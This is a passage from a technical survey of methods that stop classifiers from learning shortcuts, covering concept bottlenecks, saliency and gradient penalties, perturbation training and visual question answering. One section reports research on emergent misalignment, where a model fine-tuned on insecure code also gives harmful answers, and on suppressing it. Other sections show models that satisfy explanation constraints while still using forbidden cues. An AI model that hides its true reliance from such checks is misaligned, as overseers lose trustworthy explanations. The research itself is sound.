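where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class. With two equally common classes, H(y) is 1 bit. If the actual presence of webbed feet reveals 0.3 bits about the class and the score for "webbed feet" reveals 0.5, the leakage is 0.2. A similar formula compares pairs of concepts.

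Deletion can fail even when leakage is low. If shores and water appear together in the training pictures, accurate scores for the two concepts have no leakage by this definition, but refitting can still move the weight from the deleted concept to the other. Leakage can also be low because a model doesn't use its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck had a concept-task leakage of 0.052, while a model called ECBM had only 0.002 because it predicts the class directly from the image.

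### Paths around the bottleneck

Some developers deliberately add a path from the image features to the class, because the listed concepts are not enough for the task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the post-hoc bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues scored 52.0%, compared with 70.1% for the original model. Adding a residual path raised this to 68.0%. The class score becomes

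(weighted sum of concept scores) + rᵀz,

with r trained after the concept weights are fixed. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such a path as a direct route by which information about the task can influence predictions.

The path makes it easy to restore a deleted concept. If "water" has vector a and weight w, it contributes w(a · z)/‖a‖² to the class score. This contribution is linear in z, so adding wa/‖a‖² to r restores it exactly. Retraining the path on the original data can therefore bring back the shortcut even if no other concept is correlated with water.

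Without retraining, the path keeps whatever it had already learned about the cue. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how much this reduced the benefit of deletion:

| Gain in accuracy, points | Bottleneck only | With residual path |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue deleted | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Known cue deleted, other weights rescaled | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| Volunteers' deletions | 9.9 | 9.4 |

The path reduced the gain by more than a third when the researchers deleted the known cue, but it made little difference when volunteers made the edits. The concept weights were trained first, which may have limited the damage, because the path then only had to learn what the concepts had missed and was under little pressure to learn the shortcut again.

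### Concept ablation fine-tuning

A language model has no bottleneck of named concepts, but researchers can look for directions in its internal activations that correspond to them. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) used such directions in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Their method, CAFT, removes unwanted directions while the model is being fine-tuned. Some of the directions come from a sparse autoencoder and others from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. People interpret the directions and select the unwanted ones. If h is a vector of activations and v is a selected direction of length 1, CAFT replaces h with

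h − (h · v)v,

which has no component along v. Fine-tuning then can't improve the model's answers by using that direction at that point in the network.

This is stricter than deleting a weight in a bottleneck. In the shore example, removing the water direction from the image features would also remove the 0.8 that "shore" shares with it, leaving only the part along u. But if pictures of water also tend to have features along u, the classifier could still use those. *Concept Bottleneck Models* raises the related problem that a direction may predict a concept well without allowing anyone to change that concept alone.

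Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, 2026) compare CAFT with newer methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They treat this as a kind of shortcut, because all the training examples share a malicious persona that the coding task doesn't require. The table gives results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The task score is the percentage of new code completions that contain a vulnerability, which is what the training data teach. It was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

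| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers, % | Task score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, PCA directions | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, autoencoder directions | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| GRASP | 0.0 | 92.3 |

CAFT with PCA directions prevented most of the misaligned answers but lowered the task score by 9 points. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that removing a direction also removes information the model may legitimately need. Their method, GRASP, leaves the activations alone and only prevents fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on the direction. It fine-tunes the model once normally, finds the strongest pattern in the resulting change to each weight matrix, and starts again, subtracting that pattern from every gradient. GRASP doesn't require anyone to describe the unwanted concept in words, but it will suppress the task itself if that is the strongest pattern.

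*BLOCK-EM* (2026) also leaves existing concepts in place. It adds a penalty that applies only when fine-tuning strengthens selected features in the direction associated with misalignment.

The side effects of removing activations vary. In a second test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on bad medical advice. Removing activations along the directions GRASP had found reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 1.3%, while GRASP reduced them to 0.5%. But the model with activations removed followed the style of the training data more closely, scoring 2.85 out of 5 compared with 2.28 for the model trained with GRASP.

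Longer training can also undo a constraint on a named direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried a gradient constraint like GRASP's, using a direction they had found by comparing misaligned answers with harmless ones. The share of misaligned answers was 0.6% after one pass through the insecure code and 3.3% after two, close to the 4.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the increase to the model encoding the persona along new directions, much as the refitted bird classifier moved its weight from "water" to "shore".

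## Does a constraint on training examples hold elsewhere?

In the insecure-code experiment, misaligned answers returned although the constraint on the named direction stayed in place. Penalties on saliency maps could fail in a similar way, since they constrain one quantity computed from the model and leave the rest free. The case for expecting them to change a classifier's decision rule rests on four premises:

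1. The saliency map describes what the classifier uses near each training example.
2. What holds near the training examples also holds on new inputs.
3. The gains come from the content of the guidance and not from a side effect of the penalty.
4. The spurious cue and the true evidence lie in different places.

A misleading map can fail to highlight the lake even though the classifier relies on it. If the map is accurate but the constraint doesn't carry over, the classifier ignores the lake in its training pictures but uses it in others.

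### Equal outputs, different explanations

Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs that are equal in every training image, so x₁ = x₂. Weights of (1, 1) give the score x₁ + x₂, and weights of (2, 0) give 2x₁, which is equal on all the training data. The input gradient of a linear score is its weights, so the first explanation attributes the score equally to both inputs and the second attributes it only to x₁. The classifier's outputs on the training data therefore do not determine its input gradients.

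This freedom can help when x₁ measures the bird and x₂ measures the water, which always agree in Waterbirds-100%. A penalty on x₂ favors the weights (2, 0), and the score then no longer falls when the water disappears. But suppose both inputs measure water, and x₁ lies close to the bird, where a blurry mask allows evidence. The penalty again favors (2, 0), which improves the map. However, swapping the lake for a forest changes both inputs from 1 to 0 and lowers the score by 2 with either set of weights, so the classifier relies on the lake as much as before.

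Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) extended this argument to nonlinear classifiers in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Realistic images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and training determines the output only along those directions. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier with bounded gradients and any target map, there is another classifier with identical outputs on the data and a gradient map close to the target. If the maps are suitably scaled, the mean squared error between the gradient map and the target is at most d/D, where d is the number of directions in which the data vary and D is the number of input values.

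Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which always equals 0.4 times income. It can then add 1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes) to the score, which is zero for every applicant. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes. Gender's share of the total absolute gradient drops from 90% to 0.06%, and no decision changes. A penalty on that share would miss the bank's use of gender, but a penalty on the raw gradient for gender would still detect the 0.9, because gender is not redundant with the other inputs.

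Anders and colleagues also trained image networks to keep the outputs of an original network while their saliency maps displayed the number 42. The maps showed the number on test images as well, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The experiment shows that a network can satisfy a constraint on its explanations without changing its behavior on the data, but it doesn't show that ordinary training with a penalty produces such a network. Their loss rewarded matching the original network's outputs, whereas GALS and similar methods reward correct labels, which a bird classifier can also predict by using the bird.

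Their remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along the data. This makes explanations much harder to manipulate, but it would not help with Waterbirds-100%. When x₁ = x₂ in every example, the data vary only along the direction (1, 1), and projecting (2, 0) onto that direction gives (1, 1). A classifier that uses only the bird therefore gets the same projected map as one that uses both bird and water.

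Attention weights are even easier to change without changing behavior. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) added the penalty −λ log(1 − A), where A is the share of attention on forbidden words. In one task, the label of a biography depended only on its gendered pronouns, which were the forbidden words. A recurrent network, which passes information from word to word, reached 100% accuracy with 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns. With the penalty, that share fell to nearly zero and accuracy stayed at 100%. A network trained without the pronouns scored 63.3%, so the penalized network was clearly still using them.

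The neighboring words' vectors carried the information instead. When the design prevented this, the networks tended to enlarge the forbidden words' vectors, which offset the small attention weights. Training strongly favored these workarounds because only the pronouns could fully explain the labels. It favors them less when a legitimate feature also predicts the class.

Switching to integrated gradients does not fix the premise. For the score S(x) = x(x − 1), with a single input x, a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1, the attribution must equal S(1) − S(0) = 0, yet raising x to 2 raises the score by 2. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version for integrated gradients and SHAP, another attribution method whose values add up to a difference in output. If the possible models include enough piecewise linear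 functions, no test based on these attributions can guarantee better than random guessing about whether a model is sensitive to a feature. This result describes the worst case over models, but they also found failures on standard datasets. They recommend changing the feature many times and observing the output.

### Flat at every training point

The second premise can fail even if every gradient is accurate. As with the ten shades of gray in Decoy MNIST, a function can be flat at each training point and still depend on the cue. Suppose a cue x takes only whole-number values in training, and consider

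f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π), with gradient 1 − cos(2πx).

The gradient is zero at every whole number, so a gradient penalty on the training data is zero. But f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 2, so the function reproduces the cue exactly.

Smoothness limits this kind of evasion. If a function's gradient can change by at most L per unit of x, and the function is flat at two points a distance d apart, its values at those points can differ by at most Ld²/4. A difference of 1 between neighboring whole numbers therefore requires L to be at least 4, and with L = 0.4 the difference is at most 0.1. Closely spaced cue values also help, because the bound shrinks as d does. A lake and a forest are far apart in pixel values, so flatness at both does little to limit the difference between them unless the network is very smooth.

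Heo and colleagues proved a related result for regression with two inputs, the second being the cue. They used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, with a length scale for each input that sets how slowly the functions vary along it. Both length scales have the same prior distribution. Let r be the expected inverse squared length scale, so a small r means smooth functions. Their first theorem assumes that the gradient with respect to the cue is zero at every training point. Shifting the cue by δ then changes the fitted function by at least an amount proportional to rδ. The proof also assumes that δ is small compared with the distance to the training points. Because the bound contains a factor that depends on the input's position, it shows how the change scales with smoothness but does not give its size.

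With deep networks, developers usually can't apply the obvious fix of smoothing the function only along the cue. They have only general controls, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which also smooth the response to the true feature. For two-layer networks, Heo and colleagues derived a similar estimate in which the possible change grows with the sum of the squared weights.

A two-dimensional figure in their paper shows the effect. The horizontal coordinate determines the class and the vertical coordinate is the cue, so the correct boundaries are vertical lines. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, a small network learned boundaries that were almost vertical beside every training point but curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened them. A network trained on perturbed inputs learned two nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay.

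### Training on perturbed irrelevant regions

This alternative follows the interventional definition of a decision rule more directly. It changes the irrelevant region and requires the prediction to stay correct, without using a saliency map. If m is 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, training minimizes

Σ over examples [ ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max over ε of ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y) ],

where ℓ is the classification loss and no entry of ε may exceed κ in size. Finding the worst ε exactly is too hard for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

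- **Random noise** replaces the maximum with an average over random perturbations.
- **Worst-case search** takes seven gradient steps toward a perturbation that increases the loss. It can miss the worst one.
- **Interval bounds** pass a range of values through the network. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, a unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ has the range −1 to 2. Training then uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for the others.

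Interval bounds can cover every possible background of a training image if κ spans the full range of pixel values. But the bounds widen from layer to layer, so the method suits only small networks.

The second theorem concerns this kind of training. Let C be the largest distance, measured along the cue, from any possible input to one where training has made the loss small. The function then changes by at most 2CrΔF when the cue shifts, where Δ is the largest shift and F is the function's largest value. A small C limits the change even if r is large, so strong smoothing is no longer necessary. But the theorem assumes that C is small and does not show that training makes it so, which is the difficult part.

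It gets harder as the irrelevant region grows. In a linear example from the same paper, D irrelevant inputs all equal the target y in the training data, and the one true feature equals y plus noise with variance 1/K. Training adds random noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant input. The fitted weight is K/(K + D) on the true feature and 1/(K + D) on each irrelevant input. The table's last column gives the output if all the irrelevant inputs flip to −y and the true feature equals y.

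| Irrelevant inputs (K = 10) | Weight on true feature | Total weight on cues | Output after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82y |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 | −0.82y |

The noise averages out across the irrelevant inputs. The mean of 100 noisy copies has a variance of 0.01, so it predicts y better than the true feature, whose variance is 0.1. Stronger noise would help, but its variance would have to grow in proportion to D, and the background in an ordinary photograph covers tens of thousands of pixels. A gradient penalty doesn't have this problem in a linear model because it shrinks each irrelevant weight directly, which is a reason to combine the two methods.

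### Results on four datasets

Heo and colleagues made a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which a colored panel fills half the image, on either side. The panel reveals the digit in the training images but matches a different digit in the test images. They also used the skin lesions with colored patches and the leaf photographs, replacing the backgrounds of the test photographs with an average color.

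| Worst-group accuracy, % | Digits with panel | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

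Combining the two methods matters most on the digits, where each method alone left about half of the worst group misclassified. Measurements of the input gradients suggest why. With the gradient penalty alone, the typical gradient on the panel was only 0.0023 but still 26% as large as the gradient on the digit, so the network had become less sensitive to everything. With interval bounds alone, the ratio was only 5%, but the gradient on the panel was 6.7. With both methods, the panel gradient and the ratio were both low. The validation images for this dataset also had mismatched panels, so the researchers tuned every method on examples that contradict the shortcut.

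The fourth dataset was a six-class subset of Salient ImageNet, in which people have marked relevant and irrelevant regions. The researchers measured relative core sensitivity, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when noise in the relevant region lowers accuracy more than noise in the irrelevant region does. The score was 47.9 for ordinary training, 52.5 for the gradient penalty, 58.7 for worst-case search and 65.0 for search combined with the penalty. The gradient penalty alone lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while the combination kept it at 94.6%.

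Other explanation penalties did worse on the digits. With an integrated-gradients penalty, worst-group accuracy was 17.6%. In a small vision transformer, a penalty on attention maps left worst-group accuracy at 8.1%, the same as with ordinary training, while worst-case search raised it to 37.4%.

Perturbation training had not removed the shortcut in the skin images. When the researchers covered the colored patch on benign lesions with an average color that resembled skin, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for training with worst-case search and from 98.5% to 81.6% for training with interval bounds. With the gradient penalty added to the interval bounds, accuracy on the covered images was 82.5%. The results varied by 10 to 17 points between runs, but a classifier that ignored the patch would have shown little change. Removing a whole patch is a larger and more coordinated change than the perturbations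 the search found during training.

*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) perturbs a learned representation instead of pixels, mainly along the dimensions that carry the shortcut. Its analysis shows that, for small perturbations, the objective amounts to a penalty on the gradient along those dimensions plus a penalty on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes. Curvature is zero almost everywhere in networks made of linear pieces, so the method uses a smooth activation function to keep the curvature penalty active.

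### Penalizing gradients around each example

Robust attribution keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to a neighborhood of each example. This is needed because, as *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) showed, barely visible changes to an image can turn its saliency map into an arbitrary target while the output stays almost the same. How much the map can change depends on the network's curvature. Training for stable predictions does not necessarily make the maps stable. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), training on worst-case perturbations made maps sparser but sometimes less stable, and smoothing the network's internal feature maps restored stability.

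*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* replaces the original penalty with

λ · max over ξ of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, with ‖ξ‖ at most ε.

Here ε is a fixed radius, and ξ moves only the irrelevant pixels. The function x − sin(2πx)/(2π) can no longer escape the penalty, because its gradient reaches 2 halfway between whole numbers. If the largest gradient in the neighborhood is g, the output can change by at most gε there, since a change in output is the gradient added up along the path. (The paper states a looser bound. Its proof assumes that a small gradient implies small curvature, which is not true in general, but the simpler bound does not need that step.)

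One version of the method samples the neighborhood, another searches it, and a third bounds the gradient with intervals. Only the interval version, which the paper calls certified, gives an upper limit on the gradient. The table compares all three versions with earlier methods on the leaves, the skin lesions and a second set of skin images with an added colored square.

| Worst-group accuracy, % | Skin images with square | Skin lesions | Leaves |
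|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Robust attribution, sampled | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Robust attribution, searched | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Robust attribution, certified | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The certified version beat the earlier combination by 8 points on the images with squares and 6 on the leaves, but the two were about equal on the skin lesions. The sampled version did best on the skin lesions, though its result on the leaves had a standard deviation of 29 points. The certified version's accuracy also dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers in the network.

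The paper's tests of weight decay support the claim that older methods depend on smoothing. On Decoy MNIST, the older methods' accuracy fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its tuned value, but hardly depended on how many training images had masks. The certified version needed no weight decay there, and its accuracy collapsed only when no image had a mask.

Mask quality also mattered. Enlarging the masks so that they covered true evidence did the most damage, while shrinking them had little effect. Even with exact masks, the bound applies only within ε of a training example, and suppressing a marked cue may lead the classifier to rely on an unmarked one.

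### From training images to new ones

A constraint that holds around every training picture may still fail on a new one. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, analyzed when it carries over. Suppose a model satisfies the constraint on k randomly chosen examples, and score its violation on any input from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average violation on new inputs from the same distribution is at most

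2R + √(ln(4/δ) / 2k).

R measures how well the possible patterns of violation can match random labels, which indicates how flexible they are. With k = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is only 0.047. For a large neural network, however, R may be too large for the bound to be useful. Linear models are easier because their gradient is the same everywhere, so one example determines it.

The analysis also requires a rule that determines the constraint for each new input. If people drew the masks arbitrarily, the masks on the training images would give no information about the correct mask for another image. A language specification helps because a phrase such as "bird" and a segmenter together define a mask for any image. Pukdee and colleagues suggest using segmentation models to mark the background in unlabeled images.

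They also derived a bound on classification error. A constraint rules out some models, so fewer labeled examples are enough to choose among the rest, but it may also rule out the most accurate model. The constraint helps less as the number of labeled examples grows. For two-layer networks, the result assumes that a gradient constraint holds almost everywhere, so it does not show that satisfying the constraint at the training points is enough.

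In one experiment, the researchers gave a two-layer network the correct gradients at 20 points. Directly penalizing the error in the gradients, much as Ross and colleagues did, failed to make the network satisfy the constraint on new data. A two-step method produced a network whose gradients on new data were closer to the correct ones. It repeatedly fits a teacher model that satisfies the constraint, then trains a student on the labels and on the teacher's predictions for 1,000 unlabeled points.

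All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. For Waterbirds-100%, that means only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A classifier could satisfy the constraint on all such pictures and still change its answer when a waterbird appears in a forest, because pictures like that have zero probability in the training distribution. R4RR still classified most of its worst group correctly on this dataset, so a constraint can carry over further than the theory guarantees.

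## Do the gains come from what the guidance says?

An explanation penalty can change a network in ways unrelated to the regions it specifies, for example by competing with the classification loss. The third premise is that the gains don't come from such side effects. The most direct test of this premise comes from visual question answering (VQA), where a model receives a photograph and a question about it and usually picks the answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more.

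### Guessing the answer from the question

The shortcut in VQA is to ignore the picture. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) reports that about 40% of questions beginning with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a model can do fairly well on these questions by always giving that answer.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built the VQA-CP dataset ("changing priors") to expose this. They grouped the questions of an existing dataset by their first few words and their answer, and put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. A model that saw only the question scored 43% on the original data and 16% on VQA-CP. A much stronger model that also used the picture fell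 from 60% to 36%.

### HINT and SCR

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make models look at the picture by using human attention maps. People had received blurred pictures and sharpened the parts they needed to answer each question. These maps cover about 6% of the data. The base model, UpDn, represents a picture as a set of detected objects, and HINT gives each object r the human score

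sᵣ = E_in / (E_in + E_out),

where E_in and E_out are the average map values inside and outside the object's box. The network's own score for the object is the gradient of the correct answer's score o, summed over the object's features Pᵣᵢ:

αᵣ = Σᵢ ∂o/∂Pᵣᵢ.

The two scores have different scales, so HINT compares only the order in which they rank the objects. Each pair of objects that the network ranks in the wrong order adds the difference between its α values to the loss. If people find a banana more important than a table, but the network's sensitivities (α) are 0.2 for the banana and 0.5 for the table, the pair adds 0.3.

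UpDn also computes attention weights over the objects, and training those to match the human maps would be simpler. Selvaraju and colleagues tried this with the same ranking loss. Accuracy on VQA-CP was 39.4%, compared with 39.5% without guidance and 46.7% with HINT. They argue that a model can attend to the right region and still ignore it, because the layers after the attention step can still rely on the question alone. They also hid objects one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and 0.10 with the attention weights.

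Wu and Mooney's self-critical reasoning (SCR) can use a sentence in which a person justified the answer. It takes the nouns from that sentence and selects six detected objects whose names have similar word vectors. One loss term penalizes the model when any object outside this set influences the correct answer more than the set's most influential object does. Another reduces that same object's influence on wrong answers that outscore the correct one. For example, a sink should count toward "bathroom" and not toward "bedroom", even if bedrooms are more common in the training data.

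SCR scored 49.5% when guided by written explanations and 48.5% when guided by only the nouns in the question and answer, compared with 39.7% for UpDn. The object sets built from those nouns contained only 57% of the objects in the sets built from explanations, so a large change in the guidance lowered the score by just one point.

### The random-cue experiment

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) changed the guidance much more in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They fine-tuned UpDn with HINT on the attention maps and with SCR on the written explanations, then repeated the training with useless cues. Inverted cues replace each object's score s with 1 − s. Random cues are numbers between 0 and 1, either fixed throughout training or redrawn every epoch. The table gives averages over five runs on VQA-CP.

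| Cues | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

HINT gained 8.1 points with human cues and 8.0 with random cues. SCR gained as much with random cues as with human cues. The differences between kinds of cue were not statistically significant.

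The networks also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with human cues agreed with the other three HINT versions (both right or both wrong) on 90% to 92% of test questions, and with UpDn on 84%. The two random versions agreed with each other on 97%, so human cues may have affected which questions the network answered correctly, though not how many.

Shrestha and colleagues think the penalty works by reducing the network's reliance on the answer frequencies in the training set. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points in every version. On the original dataset, where those frequencies still hold at test time, HINT and SCR with human cues each lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

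To test this idea, they replaced the cues with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer toward zero, including the correct one:

L = BCE(p, a) + BCE(p, 0).

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, p contains the predicted probabilities, and a contains the correct targets. With this penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the network scored 48.9% on the test, about the same as with HINT and SCR. With the penalty applied to all of the data, it scored 48.2%. It isn't obvious why the penalty works so well. For a single candidate answer, the loss is −a log p − (2 − a) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = a/2. A fully trained network would therefore halve its scores and still rank the answers in the same order. The gain probably depends on how the network is disturbed during fine-tuning.

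The human cues did have some effect on grounding, meaning whether an answer rests on the relevant part of the picture. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the object that most influenced it was among the three most relevant objects. A larger share of correct answers met this standard with human cues than with useless cues, but the share was only 29.8% for HINT and 19.8% for SCR.

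A gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model has followed its guidance. Selvaraju and colleagues correctly reported higher accuracy and explanations closer to the human maps, but the closer match did not cause the higher accuracy.

### Why image backgrounds may be different

A model can raise its VQA-CP score unusually far just by forgetting which answers were common in training. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to 80% of some type of yes-or-no question in training but only 20% in the test. A model that always says "yes" scores 20% on the test, while one that answers by coin flip scores 50%. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) drew answers at random, favoring those that were rare in training. This scored 83% on yes-or-no questions, compared with 67% for HINT. HINT gained 22 points on yes-or-no questions but only 3 on questions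 with answers other than yes, no or a number.

The training subset may have helped too. Teney and colleagues point out that the questions with human attention maps have answer frequencies closer to those of the test set, so fine-tuning on them could raise accuracy regardless of the cues' content. But this can't be the only way to get such a gain, since the zero-score penalty also raised accuracy when models were trained with it on the full training set.

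Forgetting is less useful on Waterbirds. A network that guessed would score 50% in every group, so guessing can't explain R4RR's much higher worst-group accuracy or GALS's higher average on Waterbirds-100%. The cue in VQA-CP is also in the question, which no map of the picture can mark, whereas a penalty on Waterbirds acts directly on the pixels that show the water. GALS also learned a different task when the prompts changed, which would be hard to explain if the words didn't matter. A side effect could still contribute, for instance by weakening the network's response to the background more than its response to the bird.

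### Guidance that beats random cues

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) showed that human guidance can help in VQA as well. Its method trains the model to answer correctly from the relevant objects alone and to be uncertain when given only irrelevant ones. It also penalizes gradients on irrelevant objects and rewards gradients that match the human scores. The paper compared this method with HINT and SCR on three datasets with shifted answer frequencies: CLEVR-XAI (computer-generated scenes with exact masks), GQA (photographs with labeled objects), and VQA-HAT (questions with human attention maps).

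| Accuracy on shifted test data, % | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random objects hidden in training | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS, human guidance | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random guidance | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

The gain from VisFIS disappears when the guidance is random, whereas the gains from HINT and SCR did not. But the 10.5-point gap between human and random guidance on CLEVR-XAI overstates the benefit of human guidance, since random guidance did worse than none. This may be because random guidance teaches the model to be unsure when it sees the objects that matter. A fairer estimate of what human guidance added is its 4.7-point gain over hiding random objects, which needs no annotations and reaches 39.1%.

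Ying and colleagues also examined when explanations that resemble human ones accompany correct answers. They judged an explanation faithful if the model's confidence held steady with only the top-ranked objects present and fell when those objects were removed. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation matched the human scores best, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them worst. Among unfaithful explanations, the match was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

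Bad inputs may have held back the older methods. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of their GQA training questions came with all the relevant visual information. For the rest, the object detector had missed or misnamed something. A human cue may then mark the box with the cow while the model's input describes that box as another animal. Reich and Schultz corrected these descriptions in training and tested on shifted questions whose inputs were complete. The table shows how much each method changed UpDn's accuracy.

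| Change in accuracy, points | Original training inputs | Corrected training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention alignment | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +6.3 |

Aligning attention weights worked better than HINT here, so the case against supervising attention is weaker than it looked in 2019. On VQA-HAT, the same corrections did not consistently help. That dataset has much sparser object labels, and its questions refer less directly to objects in the picture.

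### Right answers without the right evidence

Shifting the answer frequencies doesn't force a model to use the picture. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) measured whether answers relied on the relevant objects. On the shifted GQA test, UpDn answered 44.6% of questions correctly, and about two thirds of those correct answers were badly grounded.

They therefore built a test that changes the picture's content. If the answer is "cat", they rewrite the model's input so that the same object is a dog or a bird, and ask again. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.1% on the original questions to 16.3% on the altered ones. Only 3.7% of answers to the altered questions were correct but badly grounded. Training on corrected inputs raised accuracy on the altered questions to 64.4% without changing the answer frequencies in training.

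*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks trained with the same guidance can also use different decision rules. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues trained one type of network on two datasets of pictures of colored shapes. Each time, a grounding loss first taught the network to draw boxes around the objects named in the question, and the network then learned to answer. A typical question is how many red squares are left of the blue circle. In one dataset, all the red squares are left of the circle, so counting every red square gives the right answer. The other dataset adds red squares elsewhere, so counting them all gives the wrong answer.

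The network trained on the first dataset scored 100% on its own kind of picture and 49% on the other kind. On counting questions with two reference objects, each identified by color and shape, it scored 8% in the sparser pictures. The network trained on the second dataset scored 100% on these questions. Both networks were trained with the same grounding loss, so the training pictures determined which rule each one learned. This doesn't directly test explanation penalties, because the loss trains the boxes and doesn't constrain how the network uses them to answer.

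Explanations were a poor way to tell the shortcut network from the sound one. One attribution method, MultiSHAP, placed a larger share of its relevance on the correct objects for the shortcut network (0.69) than for the sound network (0.62).

### Controls for guidance experiments

Any study that credits its guidance for a gain should repeat the training with at least three kinds of wrong guidance:

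| Guidance | What it preserves | What an equal gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The penalty and its strength | Side effects are enough |
| Inverted | The exact outline, with the opposite instruction | The direction of the instruction doesn't matter |
| Shuffled (each image gets another image's map) | The usual size, shape and position of the object | One general map would do |

Shuffled maps are the hardest to beat in photographs, where the object is often near the center. If they work as well as the real ones, a developer could replace the vision-language model with a fixed blob in the middle of the frame. Random maps need one value drawn per grid cell, because independent values at each pixel would average out to a nearly uniform map on a coarse grid like R4RR's. Inverted maps should remove the gain on Waterbirds and also push the network toward the background, as Rao and colleagues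 found when they guided a B-cos network that way.

A fourth run should use the same images and schedule without the guidance term. This would reveal effects such as the one caused by the unusual answer frequencies in the VQA subset. R4RR's test with 15% damaged maps does not replace any of these controls.

Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy next to test accuracy, because a network that has learned to use the right evidence shouldn't need to lose much training accuracy. Teney and colleagues ask researchers to tune baselines as carefully as the proposed method, and the same should apply to these controls. If a researcher tries 50 settings with the real maps and only the best of them with random maps, the random maps may do worse only because that setting doesn't suit them.

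## Can the shortcut be separated by location?

The fourth premise is that the spurious cue and the true evidence lie in different places. Waterbirds satisfies it by construction, but medical images often don't. A hospital may print a letter in the corner of every X-ray, and a mask can exclude that letter. But the hospital's scanner may also give the whole image a particular brightness or grain, including the part that shows the disease.

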